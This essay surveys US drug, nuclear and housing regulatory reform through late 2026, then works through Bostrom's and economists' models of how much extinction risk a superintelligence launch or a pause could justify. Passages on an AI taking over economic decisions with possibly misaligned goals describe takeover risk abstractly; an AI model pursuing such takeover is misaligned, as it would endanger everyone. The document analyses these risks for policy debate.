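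The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, drafted a model "Right to Try" law for dying patients who wanted unapproved drugs. Colorado passed the first version in 2014, some 40 states followed, and President Trump signed a federal law in May 2018, which was quick for a national campaign. Yet companies report supplying only a handful of drugs a year under the federal law. The FDA had already been granting about 99% of requests under its older programme for such patients, so the law removed an obstacle that few of them faced. It left in place the obstacles that Stillman described, such as reluctant suppliers and frightened doctors.

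| Reform | Time from demand to change | Effect | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster access to AIDS drugs | 1 year to the first concessions, 5 to accelerated approval | Approval two or more years sooner | Yes, and Congress wrote it into law |
| User fees | About 20 years | Approval about 10 months sooner | Yes, with a renewal every five years |
| Operation Warp Speed | A few months | A vaccine in under a year | No |
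| Right to Try | 4 years | Few patients treated | The law has, but few use it |

This table can't show how often reformers succeed, because failed campaigns are easy to forget, but it suggests they are more likely to succeed when the people harmed by delay know that it affects them. Crawford's mechanism works because the victims of delay don't know who they are. AIDS patients knew what they were waiting for and could protest outside the building where officials were deciding on it. In 2020 the whole country was waiting for the same product. People who will have a stroke in 2040 because nobody has developed a certain drug are in a much weaker position to demand change, so the pessimists are closer to right about them.

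### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The administration that took office in January 2025 provides a useful test of how far a government can speed up an agency from the top, because it wanted faster approvals and could order many of them.

The Senate confirmed Marty Makary, a surgeon and health policy researcher, as FDA commissioner on 25 March 2025. Mass firings at the agency started a week later, according to KIOS's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026). The agency lost about 3,500 people in early 2025, according to the trade news site BioSpace. Its leadership also changed often. At the time of the 2024 election, the heads of the two centres that review drugs had served for nine years and almost four years. At least ten people held those two jobs between January 2025 and May 2026.

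In June 2025 Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme. The FDA would aim to decide on drugs that served a national priority one to two months after receiving a complete application, at least eight months faster than a standard review. By November 2026 the agency had given vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that Democrats in Congress and outside legal experts asked whether the programme met the FDA's own regulatory and scientific standards.

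Other companies had a harder time. Makary wanted to approve drugs on one large trial instead of the usual two, but under him the agency also asked companies for additional studies. Early in 2026 it refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed itself within days. The centre responsible for vaccines, run by Vinay Prasad, the critic of surrogate endpoints, also rejected Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma twice. Prasad left at the end of April, and the FDA approved both products in August. The companies may have supplied better evidence in the meantime, but a company can't easily plan a ten-year project around such changes.

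Rick Pazdur, who had led the FDA's work on cancer drugs and left the agency in December 2025, would break up its two review centres and reorganise them by type of disease. But he told a panel in June 2026 that the administration had imposed changes from above without building agreement among the staff, and that political appointees had broken the separation between politics and scientific review (Vinluan 2026, *Former FDA Officials*).

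Makary resigned on 12 May 2026. One federal health official said he resigned over fruit-flavoured vapes, which the White House wanted him to authorise. Opponents of abortion were also angry with him over the pill mifepristone. Neither dispute had much to do with how fast the FDA approves new cures. A reform that depends on one appointee can fail because he loses an unrelated dispute. At the time, though, Fierce Biotech expected the vouchers to outlast him because the administration supported them (*FDA Commissioner Marty Makary to resign, capping turbulent tenure*).

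On 22 June the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up early trials and bring them back from China and Australia. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) lists the agency's part in the plan. Companies would be able to submit an application for a first human trial in instalments and prepare it with help from a research institution. The agency also opened a telephone line for questions and spelled out how much manufacturing data it needs before a phase 1 trial. It says companies could save 6 to 12 months by collecting no more than that. In a draft guidance document, the agency repeated its preference for approving drugs on the basis of a single large trial. A senior official told Fierce Biotech that career staff had been leading much of this work since long before Makary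 left (*Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*).

The department's own estimate is far more ambitious: the whole plan could halve the length of American trials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*. On the newer figures for drug development, that would save about four and a half years per drug, roughly as much as instant drug discovery by AI would. But a telephone line and clearer instructions will not save nearly that much. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA official who now works for a company that runs trials, told BioSpace that the agency is not the main source of delay in early trials. She blames ethics boards and the time and money it takes to get each hospital ready.

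In November, Reuters, citing six unnamed sources, reported that the FDA had quietly shelved the voucher programme. According to the report, companies could still apply, but their applications would not advance. The agency had issued no new vouchers since Makary left, and the council of appointees had become inactive. An FDA spokesperson disputed this, telling BioSpace that work under the pilot continued and staff were still meeting their commitments on faster review. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* counts nine drugs still in the programme, which may now return to reviews of 10 to 12 months. One is a psilocybin treatment for depression, whose maker had completed its application three days before the Reuters report.

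Meanwhile the FDA was struggling to replace the staff it had lost. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described the vacancies on 12 November. By the end of September the drug centre had gained a net ten employees and the biologics centre had lost 36. The FDA then missed a decision date of 22 November for Savara's treatment for a rare lung disease. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month delay* suspected that the agency was short of staff.

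The FDA also lacked a confirmed commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, on the eve of a Senate committee vote planned for 18 November. Lupkin (2026) explains in *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA* that an acting head may serve for only 210 days, but that the withdrawal restarted the count. On 30 November the administration named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner. Her predecessor's resignation takes effect on 4 December, according to a letter cited in The Straits Times' *Sara Brenner to take over as acting US FDA commissioner*. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so the agency may not have a confirmed commissioner for some time.

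Officials with enough discretion to speed up decisions on products can also use it to delay them. Brenner, one of the small group who oversaw the vouchers, had directed vaccine officials in April 2025 to delay a decision on Novavax's Covid vaccine.

### What lasts

If Reuters is right, the vouchers lasted about 17 months. The user-fee deadlines are in their thirty-fifth year and largely survived the turmoil. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies wrote in October 2026 that the FDA was generally deciding on time. Investors were so used to this that Savara's shares fell 18% when the agency missed a deadline.

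The vouchers may still have helped some patients. Any who received one of those 12 drugs eight months early keep that benefit whatever happens to the programme. It is harder to know whether other patients waited longer because reviewers set aside other work to meet a two-month target, but that would not be surprising, since there are fewer reviewers than before.

Right to Try shows that a law is not enough by itself. Change can also begin without a new law, since accelerated approval was the FDA's own rule for five years before Congress endorsed it. Like the user-fee program, it is open to any company with a qualifying drug, whoever the commissioner is. Both also need people to do the work, and an administration that dismisses thousands of staff while promising faster decisions is cutting the staffing that made decisions faster in the 1990s.

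Recent news is somewhat encouraging for reformers. BioSpace finds the FDA steadier since the spring, and the agency is again publishing policies as drafts that companies can comment on. It has also asked Congress to write a faster route to first human trials into law, which would make it harder for the next commissioner to drop.

### Reactors and houses

Drug approval might be a special case, but Crawford thinks the ratchet has been clearest in nuclear power. In the 1960s it was growing so fast that, if that growth had continued, nuclear power would supply roughly all the world's electricity today. Its share levelled off at about 10% because plants became slow and expensive to build. People dispute why that happened. Crawford mainly blames the rules that multiplied in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and above all the kind of thinking behind one principle that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission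 later adopted.

An ordinary safety limit sets a maximum dose of radiation and requires nothing more of a plant that stays below it. The commission also requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already under the limit. Crawford argues that a cost will seem reasonable as long as nuclear electricity is no more expensive than other kinds. Suppose coal power costs 5 cents a unit and an engineer finds a way to produce nuclear power for 4. A regulator can then demand another cent's worth of shielding because the plant can afford it, and the saving disappears. Under such a rule, nuclear power could never become cheaper than its rivals.

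A regulator could use the principle that way, but the written rules are somewhat different. Since 1975 the commission's guidance on routine releases from reactors has included a cost test, which originally valued a reduction of one person-rem (a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed) at $1,000. An improvement that cost far more than this per unit avoided would fail the test, however cheap the plant's electricity was. Crawford also concedes that other countries and the US Navy follow the same principle, and that some of them interpret it sensibly. The phrase may therefore matter less than the habits of the people who apply it, which are harder for a legislature to change.

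Congress has tried to loosen nuclear regulation anyway. The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed by 88 votes to 2 and President Biden signed in July 2024, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to do its work without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. It also cuts fees for developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order that gave the commission 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. The order also directed the commission to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to reconsider the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which oversees reactors at its own sites, dropped that principle from its rules.

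There are early signs that reviews are getting faster. In December 2025 the commission's staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, months ahead of the original schedule. But faster reviews do not lower the price of building materials, and nobody will know whether the reforms have reduced costs until companies have built several plants. Much of the change also rests on an order that another president could revoke. An accident at a plant licensed under the new rules could lead regulators to tighten them again, as Crawford describes. And if the rules began to stifle the industry around 1970, reform on this scale took more than 50 years.

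Housing reformers have been quicker. In January 2018 the California senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to allow denser housing near public transport. It failed in committee, and its successor failed in 2020, but a third version became law in October 2025, almost eight years after the first attempt. The state also exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its 1970 environmental review law that summer. Auckland, New Zealand, relaxed its limits on building across most residential areas in 2016, and the economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimated that this led to permits for almost 22,000 extra homes in five years, around 4% of the housing stock. Mowshowitz was right to tell the former medical student that housing was not a lost cause, though California's law is still too new to have led to much building.

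### Whether reform can beat AI

Forecasts for advanced AI differ by decades. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration*, sets itself a target of March 2028 for building an automated AI researcher. In July 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for a system that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that such a system arrives this century. None of these dates is for superintelligence, which could come soon afterwards or much later.

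These dates are about 15 months, 6 years and 23 years from December 2026. Only something like Operation Warp Speed fits into 15 months. A new campaign as quick as those for AIDS drugs or Right to Try could succeed before 2032, while one as slow as California's on housing would miss that date by about two years. Even a reform that took 20 years, as user fees did, would be finished before 2050. The prospects for reform therefore depend partly on which forecast one believes. For someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, a rule that ethics boards might accept in 2031 would come too late.

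A new law can also take time to help anyone. Faster reviews help as soon as they begin, because finished applications are always waiting. But shorter trials mainly help drugs that have not yet been through them. At the present pace, a drug that enters phase 1 in 2031 would reach the market around 2041.

AI-designed drugs, however, would go through the same hospitals and ethics boards. If an AI designs an excellent heart drug in 2033, patients will get it sooner with a trial system that has already been fixed. Reform can be useful even if it finishes after advanced AI arrives. The earlier AI arrives and the more good drugs it designs, the more patients a slow trial system will keep waiting, and the more valuable reform will be.

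Officials have loosened the rules for AIDS drugs, ethics boards, nuclear reactors and Californian flats, and some of the changes have lasted for more than 30 years. But none of the drug reforms has made the typical trial shorter. They sped up reviews and created exceptions for patients with deadly diseases, while ordinary trials kept getting longer. Most of the record therefore supports doubting that Washington will take several years off the development of an ordinary drug by the early 2030s. Operation TrialBlazer at least targets the trials themselves, but one of its most promising ideas, the single ethics board, is a proposal that the FDA has left pending since 2022.

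## How large a risk the gain would justify

Slow reform makes a gamble on AI more tempting, but how large a risk is worth taking depends on how much people stand to gain if AI goes well. Estimates of the largest risk worth taking range from about 0.001% to 97%, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people now alive would live another 40 years on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If the risk stayed at that level for life, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.

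If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies immediately. Call the chance of that x. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

The general version allows for the quality of life as well as its length. Let m0 be the mortality hazard before the launch and m1 the hazard after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life without superintelligence is then worth q0/m0, and a launch is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is better when

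x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0).

If life after the launch were both longer and twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97% to almost 99%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to stop, the choice would be between 40 years and 60, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

When a reader took the first result to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that saying so could be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that average life expectancy goes up, given the assumptions. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and it counts the thousandth year of life as no less valuable than the next one. Bostrom built the more elaborate models in his paper to address some of these gaps, but he says that even they do not support any particular policy.

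### What reform would change

Bostrom's formula can be applied to drug regulation, though he does not do so himself. As an invented example, suppose that reform would add 10 years to life without AI but nothing to life with a successful superintelligence, which would have cured the same diseases anyway. People who turn down the gamble could then expect 50 years instead of 40.

| If the launch succeeds, people live | Threshold without reform | Threshold with reform |
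|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 17% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 96.4% |

Reform halves the first threshold but barely changes the second. When quality of life is equal, the threshold is one minus the years people have without AI divided by the years they have with it. Adding ten years to life without AI therefore lowers the threshold by about 17 percentage points if people would have 60 years with AI, but by less than one point if they would have 1,400. Reform would have to add 660 years to bring the 97% threshold down to 50%. FDA reform should therefore matter a lot to someone who expects AI to deliver better drugs, but little to someone who expects it to abolish ageing.

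Ten years is also very generous. The highest defensible estimate of the deaths caused by slow drug approval is about 1% of American deaths. With a constant hazard, preventing 1% of deaths would lengthen a 40-year life expectancy by about 0.4 years. If AI's only benefit were avoiding regulatory delay, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk of catastrophe were below 1 − 40/40.4, or about 1%. If reform could deliver the same gain, no risk would be worth taking. Anyone prepared to accept a 10% risk must be hoping for much more from AI than an end to regulatory delay.

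### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and that safety work then cuts it at a steady rate r. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) × ln[ p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

years, or at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives the following waits.

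| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are proportional, so a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year is 47.5% after one year. The longest waits are in the middle of the table, because waiting gains little when safety work achieves almost nothing, unless the risk is very high, and a short wait is enough when safety work succeeds quickly.

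Equivalently, the best policy in this model is to wait until the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) and then launch. When safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, that level is 32%. If the risk starts at 50%, this means waiting nearly nine years and then taking a 32% chance of killing everyone. One reader pointed out that a few more decades of waiting would bring the risk close to zero. Under the model's assumptions, that would be a mistake because too many people now alive would die in the meantime.

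Another reader worried that a generation that redid the calculation every year would always decide to wait a little longer. The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, and that level stays the same whoever repeats the calculation. The generation would therefore keep waiting only if the risk never fell to that level.

Bostrom also considers a more realistic timetable, in which safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists. Before then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards, they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and then a long tail in which each improvement is harder than the last. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios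 the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once the system exists, and it can even make sense to hurry beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The true risk could be anything from 1% to 99%, and developers run a new test each time safety work has cut it by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The tests can distinguish a very dangerous system from a tolerable one, but they are bad at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and later after a run of failures. This assumes that the people in charge would hold back a system that kept failing.

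### Years that count for less

Most people would not swap their present life for a small chance of a very long one. Bostrom gives two reasons why refusing may be rational. People may care less about the distant future, a preference economists represent with a discount rate. Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails.

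He bases diminishing returns on a figure from studies of how people value their own survival. In his middle case, doubling a person's lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. The coin toss is then worth half of 1.67, or 0.83 of the life the person already has, so it is right to refuse. The table applies his formulas to the original choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumption | Highest risk at which launching beats never launching |
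|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| Diminishing returns only | 93% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Both | 35% |
| Both, and life after the launch is twice as good | 61% |

Discounting matters far more than diminishing returns. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth of a year today, so most of the 1,400 years hardly count. A 35% threshold is still alarmingly high, but it is far below 97%.

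Discounting usually makes waiting more attractive too. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best wait rises from about 9 years to 15. But if life after the launch would be twice as good, people who discount the future want it sooner, and the best wait falls to about 6 years. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, a 3% discount rate and the same safety progress would justify launching at once only if the risk were below 52%. Above that, waiting raises the chance that the launch will succeed by more than it lowers the chance of living to see it.

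### The price of a year

A much simpler calculation can check the figures for waiting. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die in a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Delaying the launch of superintelligence by a year would lose at most that many lives, and only if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. Since a catastrophe would kill everyone, a year's delay is worthwhile, counting lives alone, if it cuts the risk by about 0.75 of a percentage point. The exact figure is a little lower, because people who die during the delay lose nothing if AI would have killed them anyway. If the risk is 20%, the required cut is 0.6 of a percentage point.

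The delays Bostrom calculates seem too short. He assumes a constant hazard of 1/40, which means that 2.5% of people, or more than 200 million, die each year. The real rate is less than a third of that, because most deaths come late in life. If his formula used the real rate and safety work cut the risk by 5% a year, some delay would be worthwhile whenever the risk was above about 12%, instead of 32%. The correction is smaller for long delays, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged.

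Someone who wants AI only to get around drug regulators loses far less by waiting. By the highest defensible estimate, regulatory delay kills 39,000 Americans a year, or 0.011% of the population. A year's pause would then be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly one chance in 9,000.

Dario Amodei, whom Haggstrom had criticised for insisting on pressing ahead, called in September 2026 for "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he proposed outside evaluators based inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. By the simple sum, one extra year would have to cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, and two years by 1.5. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts Amodei's public estimates of the danger at 10 to 25%. Two years would have to lower a 25% risk to 23.5%. They would have to lower a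 10% risk to 8.5%, a proportional cut of 15%.

Those demands do not seem unreasonable for two years of concentrated safety work, though nobody can measure whether the work has met them. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject a two-year delay, because even eliminating the risk would gain less than the delay would lose. Different estimates of the risk therefore explain much of the disagreement over pauses among people who would all do the same arithmetic.

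### Pauses that backfire

The calculation also assumes that a pause reduces the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Companies might spend their time on paperwork that doesn't improve safety. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might leap forward when it ended, and society would have no experience with the systems in between. If a pause came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to support another when it mattered. One reader thought this last danger was real in 2023 but unlikely in 2026.

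He also explains how a short pause could become a permanent ban even without a regulatory ratchet. The people who decide when to launch will probably not be very old or very ill, so each year they will have good personal reasons to wait. By the time they are old, others will have replaced them.

How much these dangers matter depends on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which a leading company gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. It needs no new agency, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leaders are only a few months ahead of their rivals, much less than Amodei's year or two. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the armed forces or outlive its purpose. An international ban with inspections could cover the armed forces too, but if it became permanent, the work could not continue anywhere. He sees more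 promise in a limited agreement, for example between the United States and China, to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

Suppose a year's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if governments run it well and raises it by two if they run it badly. For the pause to lower the risk by 0.75 of a point on average, the chance that governments run it well would have to be about 69%. Someone who thinks governments are hopeless at regulating drugs may doubt that the chance is that high, and this doubt is a better argument against a pause than the number of people who die each day.

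### Wealth instead of years

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a similar question about growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of wiping out humanity. Society can run it for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the wealth.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% and puts 1% of the value of being alive at risk. This is worth doing as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times what a person consumes in a year. Jones starts from a figure of six times, which rises as people get richer because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should switch the AI off when the figure reaches ten.

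How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a 33% chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%. If the AI carried a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth five times consumption instead of ten. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never switch the AI on.

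These limits apply to an AI that only makes people richer. As Bostrom notes, the risk worth taking in Jones's model is much larger if AI also reduces mortality, because people who would gain little from more wealth may still gain a great deal from more years of life. With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7, so it could not justify a one-off risk above one in seven. If AI also doubled the number of years, the total value would rise from 6 to 14, and the limit would be 57%.

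Growiec and Prettner make the more pessimistic assumption that growth becomes explosive only if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-makers would otherwise hold it back. Humanity's fate then depends on whether the AI's goals match human goals. In their main case, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 30% with one, any extinction is immediate, and a planner who acts for society discounts the future at 3% a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should allow the takeover only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

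The risk the planner would accept falls sharply as the coefficient rises. At 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. At 1, the limit is 45%, and at 2, it is about 0.001%.

Part of this comes from an easily missed assumption. Their figures are consistent only if people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. In the main case, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses a factor of six. The last column below uses Jones's figure in their equations.

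| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The curvature of utility still matters a great deal, but the limits on justifiable risk are no longer close to zero. Growiec and Prettner make a stronger point when they say that economists know little about how people's caution with their own money carries over to risks to humanity's survival. They add that the heads of AI companies may be unusually willing to take risks, and that everyone else would have to bear the consequences.

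They also find that a planner with a coefficient of 1 would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30% a year, this is less drastic than it sounds, because consuming an eighth as much puts people only about seven years behind. The same planner would therefore also accept a delay of at least seven years if it removed the risk completely.

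Their main comparison has the same weakness as Bostrom's first one: it doesn't allow for a later launch. With a coefficient of 1, a planner who discounts the future at 5% a year accepts a risk of up to 34%, while a very patient one who discounts it at 0.2% accepts up to 88%. The patient planner accepts more risk because refusing the gamble means slow growth forever. If it were possible to wait for a safer system, a patient planner would have strong reason to wait.

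### Who takes the risk and who gets the years

Several readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one thought that choosing a million years instead would have made an immediate launch right in nearly every case. That is true if the only alternative is never launching. But when launch can be delayed, increasing an already very large gain also makes it more important not to lose it. With safety progress of 5% a year, Bostrom would launch at a risk of 32%, and immortality would raise that only to 33%.

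Doubt about whether AI would deliver the long lives matters more. If a successful launch has a one-in-ten chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing, average life expectancy after a success is 176 years, and the threshold falls from 97% to 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it falls to 25%. In this calculation, a small chance of ending ageing justifies a large risk, but that result may reflect the use of averages more than what a sensible person would do.

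The averages also don't show who benefits. The result of the first calculation is the same if success is certain to end ageing but only one person in ten can get the treatment. A 77% risk would still raise average life expectancy, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives with no chance of the treatment. Bostrom acknowledges that the country which leads in AI may benefit more than others, but he leaves this outside the scope of his paper.

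One critic cited a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest long lives. Almost anyone would find the second launch monstrous, and the critic argued that the first is even worse, because the survivors of the second could have descendants.

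Bostrom answered that killing a randomly chosen part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, and the second deal has very unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them he concedes that life expectancy alone can't determine whether a risk is acceptable.

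Even without such lotteries, whether a person gains by waiting depends on their own risk of dying. A healthy twenty-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the coming year, and gains if the delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points, well below the worldwide figure of 0.75. A patient with a 10% chance of dying needs a cut of almost 10 points.

Bostrom thinks society should perhaps give extra weight to the people who are worst off. This would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who believes that a person has had a full life by 70 would reach the opposite conclusion, because early death would then be the main thing to avoid and a risky launch threatens the young most. Bostrom rejects that belief, arguing that people may tire of old age only because of the illness and loneliness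 that now come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a year's life for excellent health.

Some outcomes may also be worse than death. A small group might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and several readers thought this more likely than Bostrom allows. In his formula, any failure has a value of zero. If failure instead meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the 97% threshold would fall to 49%.

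### What the calculation leaves out

Critics also complained that Bostrom compares superintelligence with medicine as it is now, rather than with what specialised AI, research on ageing or cleverer human scientists might achieve. He does consider a sudden fall in death rates but doesn't estimate how likely one is. One reader said the comparison left out the most reasonable alternative to a race. Another asked why he never mentions cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

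He replied that progress in cryonics or ageing research would be a good reason to launch later. He thought cryonics might already work, but almost nobody signs up for it, and ageing research has been slow.

The alternatives matter more than his 97% threshold suggests. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, that threshold would fall only to 94%. But people who expect to live longer can wait longer. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the doubling would lengthen the best wait before launch from about 9 years to 19. Even the reform in the earlier example, which added 10 years of life and barely moved the threshold, would lengthen it from about 9 years to 12. Reform can therefore be worthwhile even for someone who is sure that only superintelligence will end ageing, because it keeps more people alive while others make the launch safer. This is a stronger case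 for trying reform first than the principle of last resort provides alone.

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, which is its largest omission. One critic observed that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning. By that reasoning, people in 1800 should have accepted a 50% chance of very long lives and a 50% chance of extinction, giving no weight to anybody born since. Bostrom replies that moral questions are complicated enough to justify taking them one piece at a time, and that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who may live thousands of years from now.

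People now alive may also care about future generations, in which case even a calculation limited to existing people should take some account of them. Bostrom includes grandparents who would wait for the sake of their grandchildren, but he thinks that younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. He does not include a wish for humanity to continue. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) tested how strong that wish is in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Most participants did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone but left some survivors to continue humanity. More did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences.

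Even a modest concern for the future lengthens the wait considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come after them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they would wait almost 22 years instead of 9, which would cut the chance of extinction at launch from 32% to 16%.
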